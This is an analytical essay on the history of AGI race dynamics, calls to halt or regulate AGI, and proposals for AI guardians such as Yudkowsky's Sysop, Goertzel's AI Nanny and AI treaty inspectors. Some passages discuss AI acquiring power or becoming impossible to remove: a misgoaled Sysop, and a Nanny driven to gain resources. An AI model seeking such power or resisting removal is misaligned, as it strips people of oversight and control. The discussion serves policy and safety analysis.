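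Karnofsky thought Friendly AI was far too hard a problem for Yudkowsky's team, and wanted MIRI to turn it into a large academic field like string theory. Muehlhauser agreed that it was reasonable to ask how a non-profit could build a Friendly AI before the rest of the world built an AGI. Yudkowsky said he didn't think in those terms and just tried to bring resources to the problem. He would have been more enthusiastic about a public field if he could see how everyone might learn to build a Friendly AI without someone building an unfriendly one five years earlier. He estimated that only 10% of the work concerned the AI's goals, and that the other 90% was building the AI to an unusually rigorous standard. Muehlhauser worried that other people could use knowledge from that 90% to build an AGI, so MIRI might have to keep some of its work secret. But secrecy would make it harder to build the broad,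 decentralised community of academics that Karnofsky thought the problem needed.

Karnofsky then argued for restraint, saying that people had sometimes agreed not to do certain things with a dangerous technology until everyone was ready, often after a government had taken control of it. Yudkowsky doubted that politicians could understand the danger from AI. He ranked threats from easiest to hardest to explain: asteroids, global warming, engineered viruses, nanotechnology and AI. He thought governments could understand only the first three. Karnofsky strongly disagreed, and thought it wasn't hard to get powerful people's support once someone had pointed out a technology's implications for national security.

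### A model of the race

That same month, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled several teams racing to build the first AI. Shulman contributed to the paper as a research fellow at MIRI.

Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*. It chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At enmity 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at enmity 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

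Consider two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety below *s* − *Δ*. Winning that way is worth at most *s* − *Δ* to the runner-up, since that is the chance that its AI would succeed. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*. The runner-up has no reason to cut its safety if

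*s* − *Δ* ≤ (1 − *e*) × *s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *Δ* / *e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses *s* = *Δ* / *e*, or complete safety if *Δ* is at least as large as *e*. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, it chooses a safety of 0.3, which leaves a 70% risk of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, its safety rises to 0.6 and the risk falls to 40%. The runner-up would then have to cut its own safety to 0.3 to catch up. That would give it an expected value of 0.3, the same as it gets from a 60% chance that the leader succeeds, since it values the leader's success half as much as its own. The runner-up therefore raises the risk of disaster even though it never finishes, because the leader has to give up safety to stay ahead.

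*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some evidence that people behave this way. Players who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development, and players also responded to their opponents' most recent moves. The players risked no real catastrophe, so the experiment is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

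Armstrong and his co-authors compared races in which teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. With *μ* at 2, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

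Knowing more about capabilities usually makes the race more dangerous, because a team has a reason to take risks if it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close behind. Teams are always safest when none of them knows any team's capabilities, including its own. But if capability matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than only their own. With two teams and both *μ* and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 67% if they know everyone's capabilities and 78% if they know only their own.

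Adding teams usually raises the risk too. But when teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters a lot, adding teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. With *μ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

### Should a careful group join?

Most of these results are discouraging for a group that wants to save the world by entering the race. If two teams know each other's capabilities, with *μ* at 2 and enmity at 1, adding a third team drawn from the same range raises the average risk from 42% to 53%. A newcomer that everyone knows to be far behind adds no risk in the model, because the leader only has to worry about the runner-up. MIRI was in that position in 2013, but even a careful group adds risk once it gets close enough to win.

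But the model assumes that every team knows how to build a safe AI and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. Yudkowsky argued for joining the race because he thought the other teams did not know how. Suppose the existing teams would avoid disaster 60% of the time, and a careful newcomer has a 20% chance of finishing first and would then avoid disaster 80% of the time. If the extra competition lowers the others' chance of avoiding disaster to 50%, the overall chance is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 56%, and the newcomer should stay out. It should join only if the others' chance stays above 55%. But if the others were almost certain to cause a disaster, the newcomer would have little to lose by joining. The decision depends heavily on how incompetent the newcomer thinks its rivals are, and people who want to build an AGI are poorly placed to judge that fairly.

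A new team can also draw others into the race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. The field was already crowded by 2020. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reports that a survey that year found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

Armstrong and colleagues suggested encouraging teams to merge, build trust and agree on common aims. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies their model to a proposal that companies promise to share any extraordinary profits from AI, which would make losing the race less painful. A group can promote these measures without building an AGI.

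Hanson's advice to narrow the gap between competitors could make this kind of race more dangerous. If leaks cut the leader's advantage from 0.3 to 0.1 at enmity 1, the leader's safety also falls from 0.3 to 0.1. Whether leaks are good depends on which is the greater danger, one project dominating the world or any project causing a fatal accident. Hanson worried less about such an accident because he didn't expect one small team's AI to become so powerful so quickly.

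### From building to banning

MIRI never built its AI. In 2020 it announced that the main research effort it began in 2017 had largely failed. In March 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large AI training runs. In January 2024 MIRI said it would focus on policy and public communication, in the hope of an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans.

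Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, no matter who built it.

Yudkowsky still believed that a single AI could decide humanity's fate, but he no longer believed that anyone could solve the Friendliness problem in time. Trying to build safe AI first therefore no longer made sense, because the team that won the race would die along with everyone else. He was now asking for the kind of unanimous strategy he had called impossible in 2008. This is less inconsistent than it looks, since even a small chance of a successful halt is better than winning such a race.

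In September 2026 Amodei, whose company had been competing to build advanced AI since 2021, called for slower AI development in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

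## Proposals to let AI enforce restraint

A team that built the first safe AGI would still have to keep everyone else from building a dangerous one. Several writers proposed giving that job to the AI. Human inspectors can't read every program, and governments may break a treaty when it suits them, but a capable enough AI might watch every developer at once and follow the same instructions for centuries. The proposals differ in how much power the AI would have. Yudkowsky's AI would control all the matter in the solar system, Goertzel's would supervise humanity for 200 years, and Shulman's would only carry out inspections for governments.

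### Singletons and world governments

Bostrom (2005) wrote in *What is a Singleton?* that the single agency heading a singleton can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and that it effectively controls major features of its territory, such as taxation and land allocation.

A world government is one kind of singleton. A superintelligent machine could be another if nobody could thwart its plans, and so could a moral code that everybody follows because its followers treat one another better than they treat outsiders. But a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies could challenge it. Bostrom also thought a machine singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life, because it could limit itself to a few tasks such as guaranteeing security.

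Any singleton could solve global coordination problems, including arms races, and so could enforce a halt on AGI.

The main danger is a bad singleton. When one country ruins its economy or oppresses its people, some people can leave, other countries can intervene, and reformers can point to better examples abroad. Nobody under a bad singleton would have these remedies, and Bostrom thought surveillance and mind control might make it permanent. Suppose that creating a singleton carries a one-off 20% risk of permanent tyranny but removes a 1% annual risk of extinction. If tyranny is as bad as extinction, the singleton has to last about 22 years to prevent as much risk as it created, so a temporary one might not be worth creating.

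### The Sysop

Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* described a machine singleton he called the Sysop, short for "system operator", because it would act as an operating system for all the matter in the solar system. He defined it in the glossary as "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself".

In this scenario, a Friendly AI becomes superintelligent, develops nanotechnology by the fastest available route, and either becomes the Sysop or builds one. It then sends tiny machines across the Earth. Everyone can either move into a computer, with an equal share of the solar system, or stay on Earth as they are. After that, the Sysop does whatever people ask unless doing so would violate someone else's rights, for example by killing them or upgrading their mind against their will. Yudkowsky thought that people who disliked interference would hardly need to notice it. They could do anything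 they liked with their own property, and the Sysop would step in only if they tried something like turning it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house.

He preferred this to a world of many independent superintelligences because he thought such a world would go wrong whether attack or defence was easier. If attack is easier, the first aggressive AI destroys everyone who isn't already behind another AI's defences, which is the danger he compared to dealing cards until a bad one turns up. If defence is easier, someone can create trillions of conscious beings and torture them, and nobody can get through the defences to stop it. This is a good argument against leaving every AI fully independent, but it doesn't show that a single AI has to control everything. A group of AIs that agreed on a few rules might be able to enforce them together.

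The obvious objection is that nobody should have so much power. Yudkowsky replied, as McGinnis later did, that an AI need not share the evolved human appetite for power. He also treated "no one entity can be trusted with power" as a factual claim. If it were true, he argued, a Friendly AI would discover this and decline to become the Sysop, so the programmers didn't have to settle the question. But this reply assumes that the AI is already Friendly. An AI with slightly wrong goals could do terrible harm without being corrupt, and nobody could remove it.

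### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

The Sysop would still need a source for its rules. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the first superintelligence should work out what humanity would want under better conditions. He distinguished people's decisions from their "volition". If Fred asks for box A because he wants a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, his decision is box A and his volition is box B.

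The AI would model people's minds and predict what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had "grown up farther together". It would then look for wishes that these improved versions of people strongly shared. Yudkowsky suggested requiring less agreement to prevent something than to make something specific happen. That rule would suit a guardian, but he soon doubted that it belonged in the first version. If humanity's wishes proved too chaotic to predict, the attempt should fail visibly and safely.

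He saw this process as a starting point. The AI could replace itself with whatever humanity's extrapolated wishes favoured, such as another AI, a constitution or nothing at all. He hoped it would provide "emergency first aid" and "a breathing space to grow up". As people became wiser, their votes would come to match their volitions, and they could govern themselves by voting directly. The AI would therefore give up power when it predicted that humanity's extrapolated wishes favoured this, rather than on a fixed date.

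Yudkowsky expected the Singularity Institute to build the AI, and he wanted its programmers to have no more influence over the result than anyone else. When considering what they should be forbidden to do, he asked what advice he would give al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted not to ruin the future, and he tried to follow that advice himself. It would forbid them to write their own moral principles into the AI, so he could not write in his own either.

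Under Yudkowsky's proposal, the programmers could stop the project at any time before the final launch but could not adjust the outcome to suit themselves. They might also appoint a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted result and answer only yes or no. If the design failed, Yudkowsky would let them try perhaps three versions in total. Choosing among three would give them about 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of 3), compared with 4 bits for choosing among sixteen.

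These were rules of professional ethics, and Yudkowsky described nobody outside the project who could enforce them. The Last Judge is also a weak safeguard. Yudkowsky pointed out that a visitor from 1800 would find much of modern America horrifying, including some of its moral progress, so a judge might reject a good future. A judge might also approve a bad one after hearing a clever justification for it.

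Critics worried about tyranny of the majority. Yudkowsky admitted that if 80% of humanity turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the other 20%, and he called this "a real possibility". He still refused to add a bill of rights, because he thought that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He also argued that a collective system could later give each individual control over their own life, whereas a system that starts with fixed individual rights couldn't revise the rules for how individuals affect one another. This is a good reason not to make a programmer's mistakes permanent, but it doesn't protect a minority that the majority has already excluded.

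Letting an AI enforce restraint requires a complete solution to the safety problem first. Yudkowsky wrote that without a technical solution, the designers' intentions would be irrelevant to the outcome. The plan is therefore useless for holding other developers back while people work on safety.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, considered Yudkowsky's designs extremely speculative and thought they would require astounding breakthroughs. He also thought China and Russia would probably exploit an American halt. He therefore proposed a less powerful guardian AI that people could build sooner, which would delay the Singularity while they worked out how to have a good one.

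It would have these features:

- intelligence somewhat above the human level, perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes
- access to powerful surveillance systems throughout the world, both online and physical
- control of a massive force of robots, and connections to robot factories, buildings and self-driving cars
- an explicit set of goals, and a design that chooses whatever actions it calculates will best achieve them
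- strong inhibitions against changing those goals or rapidly changing its own intelligence
- an instruction to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years
- instructions to help abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of common necessities
- an instruction to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to do its work
- a strong inhibition against doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand
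- openness to suggestions from thoughtful people that it has misunderstood its goals

Goertzel called this "mildly superhuman", but a gap of that size let humans dominate the planet.

Many people told Goertzel that the plan was impossible or dangerous. The most serious objection, from Muehlhauser and Salamon, was that it is circular. According to the LessWrong wiki entry *Nanny AI*, they suggested that making a Nanny safe would require solving most or all of the problems of Friendly AI. Goertzel found it implausible that a Nanny would be as hard to build as an AI that keeps its goals while improving itself enormously. A Nanny would barely change itself, so he considered it "merely" a very difficult engineering project.

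He was probably right that this makes part of the problem easier, but Yudkowsky already thought that part, keeping goals fixed, was the easier one. A Nanny would still need goals that don't kill everyone. It would also have to predict people's informed opinions to obey the rule against doing what a majority would oppose, which is a smaller version of what Coherent Extrapolated Volition requires.

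Goertzel also dismissed Omohundro's argument that AIs would tend to seek resources and power. He thought it applied only to AIs competing with equals, and a Nanny would have no equals. But an AI without rivals can still use extra resources, and a Nanny told to prevent threats to its work would have an especially strong reason to acquire power.

Goertzel saw two ways an AI Nanny might be built. One party could install it without asking anyone else, or the most powerful governments could co-operate far more closely than they did in 2011. He preferred an open, international and democratic project. But if governments could agree to hand the world's cameras and robots to a machine, they could probably also agree on a treaty restricting AGI. Goertzel could reply that they would need to agree to the Nanny only once, whereas a treaty has to survive every change of government. That is a real advantage,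 but it depends on governments being unable to reverse their decision.

Builders might also include a secret override so that the Nanny obeyed only them. Goertzel answered that if others suspected this, they might capture and torture the builders to get the password. But suspicious people could do that whether or not the override existed, so the threat gives the builders little reason to leave the override out. Letting independent experts inspect the code would be a better safeguard.

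The Nanny's power is supposed to end after 200 years, a number Goertzel admitted was somewhat arbitrary. In *Ben Goertzel*, a LessWrong thread about his article, a commenter noted that the more intelligent AI meant to succeed the Nanny would itself be a threatening technology. A Nanny that suppressed such technologies might therefore prevent people from developing its successor. The designers could exempt approved research, but then the Nanny would have to judge which research was safe.

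Goertzel suggested that if people still had no answer after 200 years, they could launch the Nanny again. His 2012 paper *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* also allowed for a Nanny that never gave up its power and prevented the Singularity "eternally", although a year earlier he had called a permanent restriction on technology undesirable. He answered "Oops" to the objection that somebody might notice a fatal flaw just after launch, and he had no way to fix one.

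### Machine inspectors

Shulman's 2009 proposal left governments in charge. He suggested that AI systems could verify treaties. A human inspector who looks for a secret AGI project may also learn military and commercial secrets, which is one reason governments refuse inspections. An AI system could examine everything at a site and report only whether it had found a violation.

The governments in the treaty would have to build the inspector together, or at least each examine its design, since any of them might try to make it overlook their own projects or leak their rivals' secrets. It would have no robots or weapons, and any government could end its power by withdrawing from the treaty, so it could not stop a violator by itself. It could make cheating more likely to be caught, but other governments would still have to act.

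Building an inspector requires solving much less of the safety problem than building a guardian. People can test an inspector on sites where they already know the answer, and a mistake need not be fatal. However, an inspector able to understand any possible AGI project might have to be close to AGI itself, and would then arrive too late to help enforce a ban. Simpler software could still help track computer chips or search financial records for signs of a large project.

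Secrecy also makes an AI inspector's reports harder to check. Suppose the AI examines 1,000 sites, one of which is cheating. It has a 90% chance of catching the cheat and a 1% chance of wrongly accusing each innocent site. It will make about ten false accusations, so each accusation has only about a one-in-twelve chance of being true. Governments would want to see the evidence before they punished anyone, but the evidence might contain the secrets the AI was supposed to protect. They could send a small team of human inspectors to the accused sites, which would expose far fewer secrets than inspecting all 1,000.

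The same technology could give a government enormous power over its own people. Police states have needed many human informers and clerks, and AI could do much of their work. If the system reports only violations, most people's secrets stay private, but whoever controls the list of violations can add political dissent to it. Bostrom expected better surveillance to make a singleton easier to form, though widespread encryption might make some centralised singletons harder to form.

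### The case for spreading power out

In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2017), Foresight Institute co-founder Christine Peterson, computer security researcher Mark Miller and Allison Duettmann looked for ways to reduce these dangers without a central authority. They thought centralised solutions were dangerous in themselves and secure computers were a prerequisite for every other safeguard. On insecure computers, an attacker who took over the guardian would take over everything it controlled.

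Decentralisation limits the damage from a single mistake. If ten independent organisations each have a 10% chance of going bad, the chance that at least one does is about 65%, but the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion. Which probability matters depends on whether the good organisations can contain the bad one. Better computer security would help by making it harder for a dangerous AI to seize other people's machines. It would help less against an AI that could invent new weapons in a week. If Yudkowsky was right about sudden jumps in ability, the other nine organisations might not have time to respond.

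Bostrom's definition of a singleton allows a compromise, because a singleton can contain many independent groups and let its inhabitants decide its goals. But somebody still has to stop the central authority from abusing its power, and it is hard to see who could if the authority can defeat every challenger.

### Restraint without human enforcers

Yudkowsky and Goertzel both rejected bans, yet each proposed a machine that would impose one. Yudkowsky's Sysop would stop people from building dangerous AIs for as long as it existed, and Goertzel's Nanny would hold back the whole world's technology for two centuries. They objected much less to restraint itself than to relying on humans to enforce it. Goertzel and Pitt had argued that nobody could separate AGI research from narrow AI clearly enough for government policy. A Nanny would have to make that distinction every day, so Goertzel must have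 thought a more intelligent judge could make it.

Goertzel didn't think a long wait had to be terrible. When someone complained that people might learn how to build a safe superintelligence after 20 years and then have to wait another 180, he answered that they would be alive and enjoying themselves in the meantime. An ordinary treaty would not make the wait easier in this way, because it would not cure ageing or abolish poverty. But a treaty that held for 20 years would have provided a tenth of the time Goertzel wanted without anyone having to build an AGI first.

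## Those who wanted AGI research restricted

A few writers thought people should restrict AGI research themselves, without waiting for a machine to do it. They never formed a group, and they rejected different parts of the early community's reasoning. Bill McKibben thought humanity would lose little by stopping. Anthony Berglas believed for a few years that stopping was possible. Bill Hibbard came to accept that nobody could slow AI down, but he didn't think a private group should decide what it would be like. Wei Dai doubted that a private group could build it safely.

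### McKibben's *Enough*

McKibben, an American environmental writer best known for an early book on climate change, warned in *Enough* (April 2003) that genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology each threatened to take humanity past a point of no return. He feared that people would lose what gives their lives meaning. This objection applies even to technology that works perfectly, so a Friendly AI would not have satisfied him. The promised benefits of AGI didn't persuade him either, because he thought human life was already good enough.

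He wrote mainly about genetic engineering, but Sotala and Yampolskiy report that he also wanted AGI research to stop. He cited China's withdrawal from seafaring and Japan's from firearms as evidence that societies can reject technologies. Outside powers ended both withdrawals. British warships defeated China in the war of 1839–42, and American warships arrived off Japan in 1853. A worldwide ban would face no such outside threat, but neither example shows that anyone could arrange one.

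McKibben also cited more recent technologies that Western countries had restricted, including the pesticide DDT, ozone-destroying CFCs, and genetically modified crops. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that DDT and CFCs have reasonable substitutes, which AGI probably lacks, and that American farmers widely grow modified crops. Still, much of Europe kept out these crops even though they were profitable and its main trading partner used them, and its economy survived. That is hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's claim that giving up a technology is economic suicide. But a ban that half the rich world ignores would offer little protection against AGI if a single defector could cause a catastrophe.

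The Southern Baptist theologian Russell Moore (2007) wrote in *enough is not enough* that he largely agreed with McKibben, though he could hardly imagine having less in common with anyone. The Kurzweil Library's *My Son, the Robot* (2003) summarises a harsher review in *Slate*, which called McKibben's book sophomoric, unoriginal and naive about how far genes determine people's lives.

### Berglas's plan to starve AI of computing power

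Berglas, a software engineer, expected natural selection to favour whichever AI was best at taking over the world, and he saw no reason for that AI to keep people alive. In *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)* (2008), he proposed a moratorium on faster computers, hoping to delay such a takeover by a few decades or centuries.

Sotala and Yampolskiy describe him as wanting to stop AGI research as well, but his January 2012 draft is less ambitious. He wanted to restrict chips because he thought restricting programmers was hopeless. He compares preventing people from building intelligent computers to stopping the spread of knowledge, and expects that a small team anywhere could eventually build one.

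He had two reasons for urgency. First, by his rough estimate, a machine 10,000 times faster than a desktop computer would probably match the human brain. Ordinary computers could understand speech almost as well as people, and he guessed that this task takes up at least 0.01% of the brain. Second, the missing software might be short. The human genome fits on a compact disc of about 700 megabytes. If 1.5% of it codes for genes, a tenth of those genes affect intelligence, and 1% of that part differs between humans and chimpanzees, the difference comes to about 0.01 megabytes. He concluded that a few clever insights might solve the problem suddenly. The genetic estimate is very crude, because the effect of a small genetic change can depend on a great deal of machinery that both species already have.

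If 10,000 desktops were enough to run an AI, a ban on new chips would come too late. Criminals already controlled networks of hijacked computers, and Sotala and Yampolskiy cite estimates of up to 350,000 machines for the largest. Berglas therefore also wanted to destroy existing processors and return to computers a thousand times weaker, about as powerful as those of 1990. He thought they would run nearly everything people needed except games with good graphics. An AI would then need ten million hijacked machines, and a network of 350,000 would supply only 3.5% of that. The arithmetic supports his plan, but he was asking a lot of the public.

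Berglas thought Friendly AI was probably wishful thinking, but he pointed out that limiting hardware needn't stop anyone from researching it and would give the researchers more time. On this point he was closer to the Singularity Institute than he seemed. Its researchers also wanted more time, and his moratorium would have slowed the growth in computing power, which they feared would let careless people build an AGI.

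He later gave up on restricting hardware or preventing AGI in any other way. Sotala and Yampolskiy learned this from private correspondence and don't give his reasons, but he had already admitted that existing computers might be powerful enough for AGI.

### Gubrud on automation, and Yampolskiy's review boards

The physicist Mark Gubrud introduced the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. He worried more about how machines would affect relations between countries than about machines escaping control. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, he argued that automation could make countries more self-reliant and so make cooperation considerably harder. A country whose machines make everything at home would lose less from sanctions if it broke a treaty than one that depends on foreign goods.

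If the gain from cheating on an AGI treaty equals the loss from punishment, inspectors need a 50% chance of catching a cheater to deter cheating. If automation cuts that loss to a quarter of the gain, they need an 80% chance. Shulman had hoped that the dangers of AGI would lead governments to cooperate, but Gubrud's argument gives a reason to expect the opposite. It also implies that governments should negotiate early, since the same treaty would be harder to enforce after machines had taken over most work.

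Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, made the most direct moral case. In a paper he presented in 2011, he argued that AGI research is unethical and that governments should restrict it, as they restrict human cloning and some experiments on people. He had no objection to narrow AI that sorts mail or checks spelling. But he warned that an AGI could outcompete humans at everything and so lead to their extinction. It might also be conscious, so experiments on it could cause suffering. The second reason would apply even to a perfectly safe AGI, but it depends on whether an AGI could be conscious, which nobody knows how to determine.

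Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox then proposed applying this through review boards like those at universities that must approve medical and psychological experiments on people. The boards would examine possible AGI research and restrict whatever they judged to be AGI. They could supervise a project, limit its funding, or ban it partly or completely, and they would also encourage safety research.

This plan has an advantage that deserved more emphasis. One university could set up a board by itself, while a national law like Posner's or a treaty like Wilson's needs a government to act. The plan's weakness is that a private company such as DeepMind would have had no board to answer to, since American rules on human experiments apply mainly to research that the government funds or that supports applications for drugs and medical devices. Boards would also have to tell AGI from narrow AI, and a researcher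 who wanted approval could describe a project as narrow.

Yampolskiy called AGI research unethical, but in their survey he and Sotala rejected relinquishment as unworkable. These views are consistent, since people can be wrong to do something that nobody can prevent. But a board that followed Yampolskiy's moral argument would ban every AGI project it saw, and enough such bans would amount to the relinquishment that he and Sotala dismissed.

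### Hibbard's dispute with the Singularity Institute

Hibbard worked at the University of Wisconsin and had published a book on superintelligent machines in 2002. He wanted AI to benefit everyone and mainly feared that it would serve its owners instead. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, attacked the institute for ignoring politics. He thought corporations would build AIs that valued profit, and governments would build AIs that valued military and political power. Individual researchers might have better intentions, but wealthy organisations would hire them, buy their ideas or seize them. He believed only a strong public movement could force those organisations to protect everyone's interests, through an agency that monitored AI development.

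He expected the most powerful AIs to run on computers costing $5 billion, and he expected the dangerous ones to be those that could form close personal relations with huge numbers of people. So far his forecast has been better than McGinnis's claim, seven years later, that AI research could be done in a garage.

Yudkowsky answered the next day that few people want to destroy the world on purpose, and that the danger was doing it by accident. He saw nothing to fight over, because anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values could give it a fair and representative set. He thought people who tried to build an AI to serve themselves would not understand the problem well enough to succeed, and would die along with everybody else. He also knew of no rules that would make a project safe unless its researchers could have written the same rules themselves.

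The two men disagreed mostly about how likely an accident was. Suppose owners would misuse half of the AIs they managed to control, and that perfect regulation would prevent this. If 90% of AGI projects end in an accident, regulation raises the chance of a good outcome from 5% to 10%. If only 10% do, it raises the chance from 45% to 90%. Yudkowsky had good reasons to worry about accidents, but his claim that anyone able to build a Friendly AI would be too wise to misuse it was only a hunch about character. Hibbard had already warned in his critique that trusting individuals' good intentions had proved dangerous in the past.

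On 26 May 2003, Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one specific regulation, detailed enough to enforce, that would improve the odds. He said no advocate of regulation had yet met this challenge. Hibbard, who admitted he had no experience of politics or law enforcement, sent a draft three days later. Under the draft, any machine that could learn and could perform more than about 10^15 operations per second would have to start with human happiness as its only goal. Experts on human behaviour would train it to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language. People could apply for exemptions for harmless programs that needed more computing power.

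In the strict version of his enforcement plan, only a government project could build learning machines above the threshold. It would resemble the Manhattan Project, with competing designs and enough money to attract talented people away from illegal work. Chips faster than about 10^12 operations per second would go only to inspected computing centres, or would contain a device that shut them down if someone combined too many without a certificate. Police would look for informers, because ambitious projects involve many people, some of whom might quarrel or take bribes. Treaties would extend the rules abroad. A looser version would license private projects, with inspectors working inside their teams. These restrictions would have to last only until a safe AI existed.

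Yudkowsky objected to the goal, because an AI that wanted to see happy faces could drug everyone, or replace humanity with enormous numbers of tiny smiling mannequins. It would seem to work until it had the power to do this. Hibbard answered that an intelligent AI would learn what really makes people happy, such as family, freedom and useful work, just as a baby's simple liking for its mother's touch and voice grows into something richer. Yudkowsky had the stronger argument, because a better understanding of happiness wouldn't change what the AI was trying to get. By 2006 Hibbard had moved on from this design.

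But the objection doesn't apply to the limit on computing power. Yudkowsky had agreed earlier that month that the largest computers were the most dangerous, because people who didn't understand AI might use them to build one by brute force. A limit on large computers would have made that harder, and inspectors could have enforced it without judging whether any AI was Friendly. So the draft contained a fairly good answer to his challenge, but the argument was mostly about the bad answer that accompanied it.

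Under the plan, faster chips would have forced regulators to either inspect gamers' computers or raise the limit. Hibbard thought chip progress would run out at about 10^12 operations per second, but graphics cards for home computers reached that speed in 2008. A supercomputer passed 10^15 the same year, and by 2022 a single chip could do so in low-precision arithmetic. Hibbard listed events that could wreck the plan, including an AI that needed only 10^11 operations per second and a dictator who bought a million PlayStations.

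Yudkowsky and Hibbard did not persuade each other. Yudkowsky argued that Congress couldn't understand how little it knew, and Hibbard accused the institute of contempt for democracy. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), Hibbard found Yudkowsky's newer proposal clearer but complained that it still discounted politics before the Singularity.

In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), Hibbard called it impossible to slow research on AI capabilities, and he never wanted a complete halt. Companies, armies, politicians and medical researchers all had strong reasons to press ahead. Muehlhauser agreed that slowing research would be very difficult but suggested two ways to try. The first was to talk to a few leading AGI researchers, which might delay key insights by years or decades, since some scientists, such as Joseph Rotblat of the Manhattan Project, had already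 abandoned work they came to think dangerous. The second was for governments to treat superintelligence as a weapon of mass destruction, though Muehlhauser saw that this could start an arms race.

Hibbard's best argument in the dialogue was that safety research doesn't remove the need for politics. Even after somebody learns how to build a safe AI, governments still have to make everyone else use the method. The institute's usual answer was that the first Friendly AI would solve this problem, which assumes that a careful group builds AGI first.

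### Wei Dai's doubts about the builders

Wei Dai questioned the plan to build Friendly AI from inside the community. He had written a widely used cryptographic library, and cryptography made him sceptical of proofs because experts still published security proofs that contained mistakes, even after decades of research. He thought that proving an AGI Friendly would probably be much harder, and that nobody would have decades to improve the methods. An error would also be more dangerous, since a flawed proof of Friendliness might kill everyone, whereas a broken code can be replaced.

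In a 2011 post on LessWrong, he also considered the danger that people trying to build a Friendly AI would build an unfriendly one. He expected this danger to be greatest for teams of intermediate ability, because a weak team couldn't build an AGI and a brilliant enough team would get it right. A small institute trying to recruit better researchers would therefore find it hard to tell whether each good recruit might bring it closer to success or only make it competent enough to cause a disaster.

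Wei Dai wrote that if building a Friendly AI would take at least ten people with an IQ of 200, there was little point in trying to build one first. He suggested that it might be better to make people more intelligent, or to run human minds on computers, and leave AI to them. He assumed that humanity would want a Friendly superintelligence eventually, so he was not asking for a permanent ban. But his argument is a reason to delay AGI even if you completely trust the builders' motives. Unlike the other dissenters, he got a sympathetic hearing. Muehlhauser began his 2012 series on strategy with Dai's question about which direction to nudge the future in.

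### Why they had little effect

The dissenters had few allies and often rejected one another. Days before the institute's first Summit, Hibbard (2006) complained in a message titled *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* that no speaker seemed likely to call for regulating intelligent machines. McKibben was on the programme, but Hibbard thought McKibben's total prohibition would be politically impossible, and also shameful because it would deny people better lives. Environmentalists were an obvious source of support, but Publishers Weekly observed in its review, *ENOUGH*, that even committed ones had avoided McKibben's subject.

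Hibbard also admitted in 2012 that he had failed to reach a wide audience, despite letters to *The New York Times*. He partly blamed AI experts, who tended to talk about benefits on television. He thought they dismissed the danger because they considered only machines escaping control, and overlooked a small group using AI to dominate everyone else. Sotala and Yampolskiy also thought regulation looked unlikely, given the AAAI panel's scepticism.

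The lack of an enforcement plan explains less than people might expect about why the community judged halting AI infeasible. Hibbard and Berglas proposed enforcement plans that targeted chip manufacturing as the weak point, years before Branwen studied it in detail. Their plans were rough, but plans for building a Friendly AI were also rough and still attracted donors and staff.

What follows is conjecture. Hibbard and Berglas published their proposals on mailing lists and personal websites, where few officials would have found them. McKibben had a large audience, but he wrote mostly about genetic engineering and then spent years campaigning on climate change. The people most willing to believe that AGI could kill everyone were mostly transhumanists, who disliked bans, while people who disliked the technology for other reasons seldom believed it was coming. Moore's agreement with McKibben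 suggests that a broader coalition was possible, but nobody seems to have tried to organise one around AI.
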